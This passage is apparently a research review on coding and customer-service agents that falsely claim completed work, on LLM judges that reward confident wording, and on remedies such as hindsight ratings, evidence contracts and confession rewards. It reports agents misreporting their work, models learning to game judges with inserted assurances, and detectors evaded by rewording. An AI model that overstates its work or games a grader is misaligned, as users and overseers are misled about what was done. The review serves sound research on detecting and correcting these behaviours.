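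Plain error explains some of the failures. When the researchers gave a model a single proof with a defective step, in some runs the model restated the step correctly and approved it, apparently without noticing the change. It may have recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking the one it was given. This explanation is less convincing for an agent that says it has read files it never opened, since its tool record shows which files it read.

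Smyth and colleagues think user approval may contribute, but they didn't test this, relying instead on the theory of partial observation and on earlier experiments with human raters. Their benchmark adds strong evidence that the behaviour exists, but no independent evidence that approval causes it.

In *AgentSWE*, the agents received automatic scores on a few example cases while they worked. Of their 61 final reports in the audited tasks, 40 claimed the work was complete. The work record contradicted nine reports, all of which were among those 40. If contradictions were unrelated to whether a report claimed completion, the chance of this would be about 1.6%.

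Rewarding agents for claiming success could produce this one-sided pattern, but the low success rate on these tasks is a simpler explanation. A report of failure is false only if the work succeeded. The agents that the models built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on new cases, so even random reporting errors would have overstated the work far more often than they understated it. A fairer test would include many tasks that the agent had finished, to see whether it sometimes reported those as failures.

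Both benchmarks show that an agent can overstate its work when no user is present. Earlier training on approval could still have an effect, because a habit learned from users could persist without them. To separate the causes, a developer could save copies of one model after it learned to imitate human text, after training on software tests, and after training on user reactions. Each copy would write a report on the same unfinished job from the same work record. If false claims became more common only after the last stage, user approval would be the likely cause. If they were already common after the first, approval would at most have strengthened a habit the model had learned from people's writing.

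## Automatic judges that stand in for user satisfaction

Most conversations with a coding agent end without a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 programmers who used Cider Chat, Google's internal coding assistant. The programmers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, in only 2% of conversations. Developers can supplement these ratings with an automatic judge, a language model that reads a session and estimates whether the user was satisfied or the task succeeded. Unlike a reward model, a judge is usually a general-purpose model following written instructions. A judge can score every session, so a bias toward confident reports would affect far more data than a few mistaken thumbs-ups would.

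### Satisfaction inferred from users' messages

Researchers at Google used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. It sorted each user message after the first into one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers converted these categories to scores between −1 and 1 and averaged them over the conversation. About 7% of turns were labeled negative and 1% positive, so the method yielded positive or negative feedback more than 13 times as often as the thumbs buttons did. Human reviewers agreed with 75% of the labels in a sample.

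The judge often mistook pasted error messages for anger. Nam and colleagues therefore had a model separate out these messages and scored only the programmer's own words. This measures tone better but discards useful evidence. If an agent reports "Fixed" and the programmer replies with only a crash listing, the reply would probably count as neutral. Cursor treats such a reply as a reliable sign that the agent failed.

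Nam and colleagues suggest using the scores to find conversations worth studying and to select training examples. They also warn that a user may be satisfied with a response that is plausible but subtly wrong.

*WildFeedback* (2024) describes a system that builds training data from inferred satisfaction. It uses a method called SPUR, in which GPT-4 reads conversations that users rated with thumbs and lists signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. A model then looks for those signs in unrated conversations. In a public collection of 148,715 chatbot conversations, about 12.8% contained such signs, and dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by more than two to one. Because the list comes from thumbs ratings, it can reproduce their mistakes. If users gave a thumbs-up to false reports of completed work because they believed them, their replies to those reports would become examples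 of satisfaction.

A user's thanks are a weak sign of success, as in Kongsilp's experiments. In an example from *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), an assistant told a user that the requested dates weren't available and offered to check others. The user declined and thanked it, and the paper's system predicted satisfaction mainly because of the words "Thank you". The assistant had been honest, so a judge of this kind doesn't always penalise admitted failure.

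An automatic judge can agree with human reviewers about user satisfaction without showing that the work was done. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model scored satisfaction with coding help from 1 to 5, and manual reviews agreed in over 87% of cases. The reviewers also relied on users' thanks and complaints, so the figure shows that the model could recognize users' reactions, not that the code worked.

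### Failed tasks that agents reported as successes

A judge could instead estimate whether the task succeeded. Laksh Advani tested this in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, using 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on τ²-bench. The benchmark determines whether each run succeeded by checking the final state of its database, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent said.

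Agents failed in 1,730 runs, which Advani sorted by the wording of the closing message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" marked a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human, for example, marked an admission of failure. Messages with both or neither counted as unclear. A manual check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of their labels.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
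|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the database, but in telecom the simulated customer can independently check the state of the system. A customer who sees that a fix hasn't worked can say so before the agent closes the conversation, which would make it harder for the agent to falsely claim success.

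The contrast suggests, but doesn't establish, that checking caused the difference. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the benchmark, it has only 15 false claims, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways. The mix of models among the failures also matters, because false claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The labels are a less likely explanation. Several of the phrases concern refunds and reservations and might miss claims about phone service, but even if every unclear telecom message were a false claim, the share would be only 21%.

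Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, instead of writing a closing message, and separate tests check what they changed. Two of the four agent designs always recorded success, so Advani excluded them, along with runs where the agent recorded nothing. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had recorded success. These agents used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

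### How well judges detected the false claims

Advani gave 295 of the customer-service runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and stated its confidence, which Advani converted into a failure score between 0 and 1.

The results use a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false claim of success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a judge that tends to rank the two backwards scores below 0.5.

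The highest score for any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58. Adding the benchmark's list of required actions raised that to 0.63, so even a judge that had the correct answer often failed to apply it. Asking judges to work through a checklist or go turn by turn helped little.

The judges also preferred false claims of success to admissions of failure. Both kinds of run had failed, so an ideal judge would treat them alike and score about 0.5 when comparing them. The actual scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, so the judges usually considered the admitted failure worse. A developer who used these judges' ratings as a reward would teach agents to claim success after failing.

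Advani attributes this to confident closing language. The three judges measured rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points more "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the outcome. But wording can't fully explain the preference, because it persisted when the judges saw only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs. The record of an admitted failure may also look worse, for instance because the agent stopped before making any changes.

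A small experiment tested how the wording of an agent's closing message affects automatic judges. GPT-4o rewrote honest closing messages as confident reports of success and left the rest of the run unchanged. This change in wording alone led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, to each change their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%).

On AppWorld, three of the judges saw the list of commands the agent had sent to the apps, and in two of the three tests they also saw the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, from GPT-4o when it was also told that commands that only read data can't complete a task that requires changes. Advani interprets this as another failure to detect false success. The result is limited evidence for that, because the tests compared false claims only with admitted failures, and a judge that correctly marked every run as failed would also score about 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's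 scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more informative because it again rated admitted failures as worse than false claims. Advani suggests that judges mistook long, complicated sequences of commands for progress.

### A simple text classifier

Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to distinctive ones. On customer-service tasks that hadn't appeared in training, the classifiers separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, and a much larger neural network did no better.

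Since the labels came from phrases in the closing messages, a classifier trained on the same text might simply relearn those phrases. Advani checked this in three ways:

- Removing the classifier's 30 most important words and phrases lowered its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- On AppWorld, where neither the labels nor the classifier's input included any closing text, the AUROC was 0.95.

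The first two checks make simple relearning unlikely. However, the 0.940 comes from a test whose tasks also appeared in training, so the classifier could partly have recognised tasks that agents often fail. The AppWorld classifier had the different and easier job of telling false claims of success from admitted failures. A developer would need to tell false claims from real successes, which this classifier never had to do.

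Advani reports that when each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught only 13%. This comparison exaggerates the classifier's lead. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The classifier also has a clearly higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

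The classifier relies heavily on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms. It may help staff decide which sessions to read, but using it as a reward would be riskier, as with the detector for coding reports.

### The same actions with a more confident account

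*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a larger test, based on 800 runs by agents that operate websites. The researchers rewrote the reasoning the agents had written at each step but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one run, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the original run a failure. It judged the run a success when the rewritten reasoning claimed that the agent had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed it, although the record still showed the wrong click.

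Invented progress of this kind misled judges more than a confident style did. The table shows the increase in the share of failed runs that judges accepted as successes, both with ordinary instructions and when judges were warned not to trust the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Ordinary instructions | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
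| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |

Judges that were better at interpreting the screenshots resisted more, but greater resistance often meant rejecting more runs that had succeeded.

In a separate test, the researchers ran two agents based on GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They told the first to report problems plainly and the second to play them down. The agents succeeded almost equally often, but two judges overestimated the second agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points. A developer choosing between the agents on the judges' scores would have picked the second because of its confident wording.

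Self-praise doesn't work without some plausible content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested several fixed texts, submitting each as the answer to all 805 requests in a benchmark where a GPT-4 judge compares two responses. Persuasive texts, such as one asserting that it was accurate, relevant and complete, won less than 1% of comparisons against real answers. Another text won 76.8% after an adjustment for length, but this had little to do with persuasion. It imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about which answers it was comparing.

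Persuasion is more effective when it accompanies real work. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive wording to solutions to math problems, and six of the seven techniques raised their win rate with a Qwen 2.5 judge. Overstated reports by coding agents are closer to this case, since the agent has usually done part of the job.

Most of these judges are now old. Newer ones still make mistakes, but there is less evidence about them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined persistent errors by GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model on phone tasks. The judges accepted failed runs because the final screen looked right, the agent had done part of the task, or they overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". They also rejected successful runs when the result wasn't visible on the screen. The claim-by-claim detector for coding reports, which uses the much newer GPT-6 Astra,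 did far better than Advani's judges, but its task is narrower and it can check each claim against the work record. No one appears to have published a test of a judge of that generation on Advani's runs.

### Models trained on a judge's scores

These experiments all test fixed judges on existing or rewritten text, but *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how training on a judge's scores taught the team's simulator to insert the assurances of success mentioned earlier. The simulator predicts, for example, what a terminal will print after a command. The judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency, and the team multiplied the average by five to get a score out of 25. For some examples, a program also checked the prediction and gave it either 0 or 25. When combining the two scores, the team gave the judge's score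 nine times the weight of the program's.

One of these assurances was "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The model also learned to raise its scores by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. If the 9-to-1 ratio is a weighting within each example, an assurance that raised the judge's average mark by 0.6 would add 2.7 points to the reward, more than the 2.5 points that depend on the program's check.

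In response, the team used the program's checks as an anchor and had the judge require an exact match wherever the correct output was predictable, so that praise there didn't raise the score. It also showed the judge only the prediction, without the model's reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* doesn't report how often the assurances appeared before or after these changes.

This is the closest training example to an overstated completion claim, because the reward favoured nearly the same words. One important difference is that the model was predicting a computer's output, and no user was relying on its account of finished work. Such a simulator could also impair agents trained inside it by reporting that failed commands had succeeded.

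*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a different weakness. An optimiser that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve a judge's scores learned to begin every explanation with the same empty preamble, full of the judge's preferred terms. The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with people on 80% of a 15-item sample, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories. A check on a small sample can therefore make a judge look much safer to train on than it is.

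Asking a judge to compare two answers may not stop a model from exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which the model was rewarded for whichever of two solutions the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

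## Tests of ways to correct the signal

A developer who wants to keep learning from users' reactions can change when users react, what they see beforehand, or what earns a separate reward. Two simpler fixes were tested in the booking experiment, filtering out harmful conversations and mixing in safety data, but the assistant still had a reason to hide failures. Another fix, modelling raters' blind spots, requires knowledge of their beliefs that no developer has.

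### Ratings after the outcome

A user who rates an assistant straight after a conversation is partly predicting how well its advice will turn out. Someone who likes a shopping assistant's advice about a television expects the television to have the right features, and that expectation comes largely from the assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings teaches the assistant to raise users' expectations, whether or not the users end up better off.

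In simplified notation, they compare two values:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\,U(s,z), \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,z).$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as the television's actual resolution, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit the user can expect from the choices they then make. An immediate rating, $V_{\text{now}}$, uses the user's beliefs $b$, which the assistant can influence through $z$. A hindsight rating, $V_{\text{later}}$, uses the probabilities $P$, which come from the world or from a simulation that has no access to the conversation, so the assistant can raise this rating only by helping the user choose better. Telling a customer that a 4K television is 8K raises $V_{\text{now}}$, but it lowers $V_{\text{later}}$ if the customer needed 8K and buys the television.

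Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to the ideal. If each step into the future counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the possible error after $N$ steps is proportional to $\gamma^{N+1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible error halves about every seven steps. The proof assumes that the rater registers gains and losses as they happen, so longer hindsight offers little protection against a fault that nobody notices.

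In the main experiment, a simulated customer needs one particular feature and chooses between three versions of a product. The assistant knows the price and eight features of each version, though some features are unspecified. The customer can see at most the prices. The true benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable version divided by the price the customer paid.

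The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. It compared the service at two stores, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. For immediate feedback, it chose the better store after deciding what to buy. For "partial hindsight", it chose after finding out whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers trained two smaller Llama models on each kind of feedback, using DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that relies on a separate reward model.

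With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true benefit fell. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true benefit of −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true benefit was 0.18. The gap in true benefit between the two types of feedback was smaller with DPO, which scored −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. The result also held for assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses. Hindsight still helped when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, though true benefit under PPO was then 0.12.

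Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each person used one assistant in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read answers the assistant had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

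| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, and an A/B test that used them would have slightly favored the worse assistant. Hindsight can therefore improve model selection even if a developer never trains on it.

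These people judged the finished assistants, but the training feedback came from the simulated customer. In a separate check with 30 people per scenario, the simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten scenarios. It seems to be a good substitute for shoppers, but judging code is harder.

Partial hindsight covers only the product the customer bought, so it can also miss false claims about the others. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on partial hindsight recommended a $950 model and said it was the only one that qualified, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 model and found that it met the requirement. The true benefit was 0.81 because the customer overpaid, but partial hindsight did not reveal this. A coding agent could similarly keep its rating by leaving out a problem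 that the user never encounters.

Nobody appears to have trained a coding agent on hindsight ratings, so this remedy has been tested only on something similar to completion claims. A developer can often produce a real outcome more easily in coding than in shopping. In the invoicing case, the product could run the tests for all three files and show the programmer the failures before asking for a rating. This could matter a lot, since Li and colleagues' simulated users were about half as likely to think a failed website task was done after seeing what had changed on the site.

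Ratings based on a later test run might not reward honesty, though. The run finds the same fault whether the agent wrote "All tests pass" or admitted that it had tested one file, so both reports could get the same poor rating. In the shopping experiment, the rating reflected the bad purchase that false information had caused. Similarly, a programmer who believes the false report may send out wrong invoices, while one who reads the honest report may test the other files first. A hindsight rating would need to reflect that difference, or the rater would need to compare the test results with the agent's original claim.

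Waiting for real consequences also leaves the developer with less data. Suppose 5% of users answer a question at the end of a session, which is about the share who did in the OpenHands study, and a fifth of those users answer again two days later. The developer then needs five times as many sessions to collect the same number of ratings. It is also harder to tell which session caused a problem. If the programmer accepted four edits before the wrong total appeared, and the developer spreads the blame evenly, the three sound edits lose as much reward as the faulty one. Running tests straight away avoids both problems but finds only the faults that the tests cover.

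### Evidence beside the claim

No published experiment appears to have compared raters who see only an agent's claim with raters who also see the command output behind it. Researchers could easily run one by showing one group the sentence "All tests pass" and the other group the same sentence above the test log, then counting how often each group accepts a false claim.

The closest study with people, *From Watching to Steering* (2026), compares two ways of presenting the work record. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded runs, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, a tool that displays the record visually, and 76% with the ordinary logs of OpenCode, a coding agent. Everyone had the record, so the study can't show how much having one helps. It suggests that attaching a raw log isn't enough,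 because experienced users who were asked to look for problems still got about a quarter of the answers wrong with the ordinary logs. A user who is about to accept an agent's work has less reason to look for problems than they did.

Automatic judges benefit slightly from similar evidence. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested judges on AI-built websites, asking them to predict which of two sites people preferred and to check whether a site worked correctly. Judges given only the code were 65.6% accurate. Adding static images raised accuracy to 67.6%, and adding a record of an agent using the site raised it to 69.1%. Judges can still fail to use the evidence they have, as Advani found when judges approved failed runs despite being given the list of required actions.

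Another approach is to make the agent put the evidence in its report. For *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues wrote 100 tasks in which a necessary tool had already failed. In some, a test runner had crashed or an attachment was missing. Six models wrote the final message under three sets of instructions. The basic set asked for an accurate and helpful response, and the second also prohibited unsupported claims. The third, called an evidence contract, required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Human annotators labelled all 3,600 responses.

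| Share of responses with | Basic instructions | Ban on unsupported claims | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| a false claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| useful help | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

One test measured false completion claims directly, but it tested instructions rather than training. An instruction that only forbade false claims cut their rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the evidence contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

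The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because many of the tasks put pressure on the model to mislead. Under the basic instructions, the three models tested first made almost no false claims when the request was neutral. The rate reached 85% when the user forced them to choose between set answers, and those requests account for about 60% of their false claims. Every task also involved a failure, so a model that always reported failure would have looked perfectly honest. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out would require matching tasks where the tools worked.

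No users rated the reports either. If users dislike reading about limitations, training on their approval could teach the agent to leave the limitations field nearly empty. The agent could also invent the evidence. Software that copies output directly from the work record would prevent that, but the agent might still choose a misleading excerpt.

Yang and colleagues found a case in which an agent ran a code checker but kept only one line of the output, which gave the number of files checked and ended with "No fixes applied." The agent then told the user that everything was clean. The line showed only that the check had finished, and later validation found a formatting error. The researchers propose that a completion claim should identify the version of the work it covers, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. They haven't tested whether this changes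 users' decisions. A hurried programmer might well read "No fixes applied" as good news, so the display would also need to include what the line does not establish.

### Rewards for honest self-reports

Developers can also reward honesty directly. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't finish impossible tasks, and GPT-5 was deceptive much less often than o3 on coding tasks with an obstacle. In a later OpenAI test, models had to report that a search tool was missing. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed many parts of Astra's training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding honesty.

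OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions separates honesty from task success more completely. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model writes its main answer and then a confession about any misbehaviour. The confession earns a separate reward for honesty that doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. The trained models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. The paper also describes self-report fine-tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and made them more willing to admit hidden objectives that researchers had given them. Both methods address something similar to completion claims, but a confession after the answer differs from an honest report to the user.

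Rewarding confessions separately could still leave the agent making false reports to users. In the earlier example, with 30% of users checking, a false claim earned an average approval of 0.645 and an admission of failure earned 0.20. Suppose an honest confession earns another 1 point. An agent that tells the user "All tests pass" and then confesses to the developer gets 1.645 points, while an agent that is honest with both gets 1.20.

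The developer could show users the confession, but users would then give lower ratings to agents that confess. Or the developer could withhold the approval reward whenever the agent confesses to overstating its work, but the agent could then keep the reward by not confessing. Confessions may therefore be more useful for monitoring agents and comparing candidate models than for correcting the approval signal. But a developer who rejects candidates for confessing too often would favour models that do not confess.

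*Split Personality Training* raises the further concern that training a model to confess could affect its ordinary work, because both use the same weights. It instead trains an honest persona in a small set of additional weights, which the developer switches off while the model produces its main answer. Because these weights are off at that point, the training has no side effects on the model's ordinary behaviour, but it also can't make the original report more honest.

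### When rewards don't cover honesty

When training rewards only correct work, how often a model admits failure can depend largely on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, taught small language models to admit failure on an arithmetic puzzle, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share of failures admitted changed little, from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after.

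When the researchers kept the data and random seed fixed and changed only how the software divided up the calculations, which caused tiny differences in rounding, admissions ranged from 19% to 85%. A developer who trains one model with a remedy and another without it could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the remedy. Feng and colleagues found less variation in some other model families, but repeated runs are still the safest way to find out how much a model varies.

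They also tried rewarding the model directly for admitting failure. In small tests on the puzzles, this could create or restore the habit, as long as the model still sometimes admitted failure. In Python programming tasks, the reward didn't work once the model had stopped admitting failure, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces. If a model admits failure once in 10,000 failed attempts, a batch of 1,000 failed attempts has only about a 10% chance of containing an admission to reward. Developers should therefore add the reward before the habit disappears, or first train the model on examples of admitting failure.

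Another remedy penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. On the puzzles, this penalty halved the variation between runs in how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model admitted failure, but the model solved 6 percentage points fewer of the puzzles. With a 7-billion-parameter model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the share of puzzles solved rose by 7 percentage points. These claims are similar to an agent's claims of completed work, although they concern only short answers.

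In the Python tasks, Feng and colleagues combined this penalty with a reward for admitting failure, while deliberately corrupting the task reward so that it favoured claiming to pass. The combination did not reliably preserve honest reporting. This result is the most relevant to approval ratings because user approval may create a similar conflict. Adding an honesty reward may therefore not be enough while another reward favours the false claim.

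### How large the reward should be

An honesty reward can be too small or too large. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "correct" earned a reward $b$ without any check, even if the function was buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and it earned $r$ if a program confirmed the failure.

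During training, the model answers each question several times, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$, trying to find one earns $pr$ on average. On a buggy function, an honest attempt therefore beats the false answer when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so $r$ had to be more than 1.36 times $b$. Honest answers on buggy functions nearly disappeared when $pr/b$ was 0.95 but survived when it was 2.

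Raising the ratio further made the models report bugs that weren't there. The table gives the share of correct functions that each model called correct, based on one training run at each ratio.

| Model | Before training | $pr/b = 2$ | $pr/b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coding model | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | 74% | 78% | 52% |

This happens because training on buggy functions makes the model more likely to write "buggy" for any function, even a correct one. At the higher ratio, that effect outweighs what the model learns from the correct functions. Similarly, an agent rewarded too much for admitting failure could start to report finished work as unfinished.

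The mix of training tasks also matters. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model only on buggy functions, it labeled no correct function as correct after 30 steps. Tests that contain only failed tasks would not reveal this problem. A developer who rewards agents for admitting failure on impossible tasks should therefore also include many tasks that the agents can finish, and check that they still report finishing them.

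The experiments also favour checking the evidence over rewarding admissions in general. In a version with logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward for valid proofs with a lottery that initially gave the same average reward whether or not the proof was valid. At a ratio of 0.95, just below the threshold, honesty fell in all eight runs, then recovered in the four that checked the proofs and collapsed in the four that used the lottery. Checking taught the model to write better proofs, which increased the reward for honest answers. The models were judging functions and puzzles that they hadn't written, so the experiments test something similar to completion claims. An agent's admission of failure also needs a different kind of evidence, such as the message from the error that stopped it.

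### Penalties that favour vague reports

Instead of rewarding admissions, a developer could use a detector to penalise false claims. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector caught 87% of unfaithful claims. In the worked example with 30% of users checking, a false claim has an advantage of 0.445 in approval, so a penalty of about 0.51 for each detected claim would cancel it. But the 87% was measured on reports written with no incentive to avoid the detector. If training taught the agent to word its claims so that the detector caught only 20%, the same penalty would reduce the reward for a false claim by only 0.10 on average, and false claims would again have an advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that some undetected deception remained even with a very sensitive detector.

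Reading a model's internal activity instead of its words may not solve this. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activity before the model trained on the logic puzzles, then applied it to ten models that had learned to give false answers. The classifier still ranked true and false cases well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original cutoff, it accepted 55–98% of the false cases as true. A developer would have to keep recalibrating such a classifier as the model changed.

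False alarms create a second problem. The detector can wrongly flag any claim in a report, so an agent can lower its risk by saying less. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful claims, and the reports in its test contained nearly six scored claims on average. If false alarms are independent, an accurate report with six claims has about a 13% chance of at least one, compared with 4% for a report with two.

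Even a perfect detector of false claims would encourage agents to report less if the developer penalised false claims and rewarded nothing else, since an empty report contains no false claims. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said it had added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one of them. A useful correction would list the places where it had succeeded and mention the one it missed. Withdrawing the whole statement would also remove the false claim, but the user would lose the accurate information.

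Yang and colleagues propose testing for this with an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report of the same work. A good evaluation would give all three the same score for the task and give the faithful report the highest score for reporting. The table applies two invented scoring rules to the invoicing job. The first subtracts 2 points for a false claim. The second also adds 1 point for each of three facts the programmer needs: which files the agent changed, which tests passed and which files remain untested.

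| Report | Penalty only | Penalty and credit for facts |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated: "I changed these three files. All tests pass." | −2 | −1 |
| Faithful: "I changed these three files. The tests for the first pass. I did not test the other two." | 0 | 3 |
| Over-hedged: "I made some changes, but they may not work." | 0 | 0 |

The penalty alone can't distinguish a faithful report from an over-hedged one. Crediting a fixed list of facts fixes this without rewarding extra detail, but someone has to choose those facts for each task.

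The three-way test is still only a proposal. A scoring method that passes it would rank the reports correctly before training begins, but an agent might still learn to exploit the method during training. Yang and colleagues also leave open whether training on this kind of feedback would make reports more faithful without reducing how much work agents complete. Developers could give the same three reports ordinary approval ratings, to measure how strong a preference for overstated claims a separate reporting score would have to overcome.
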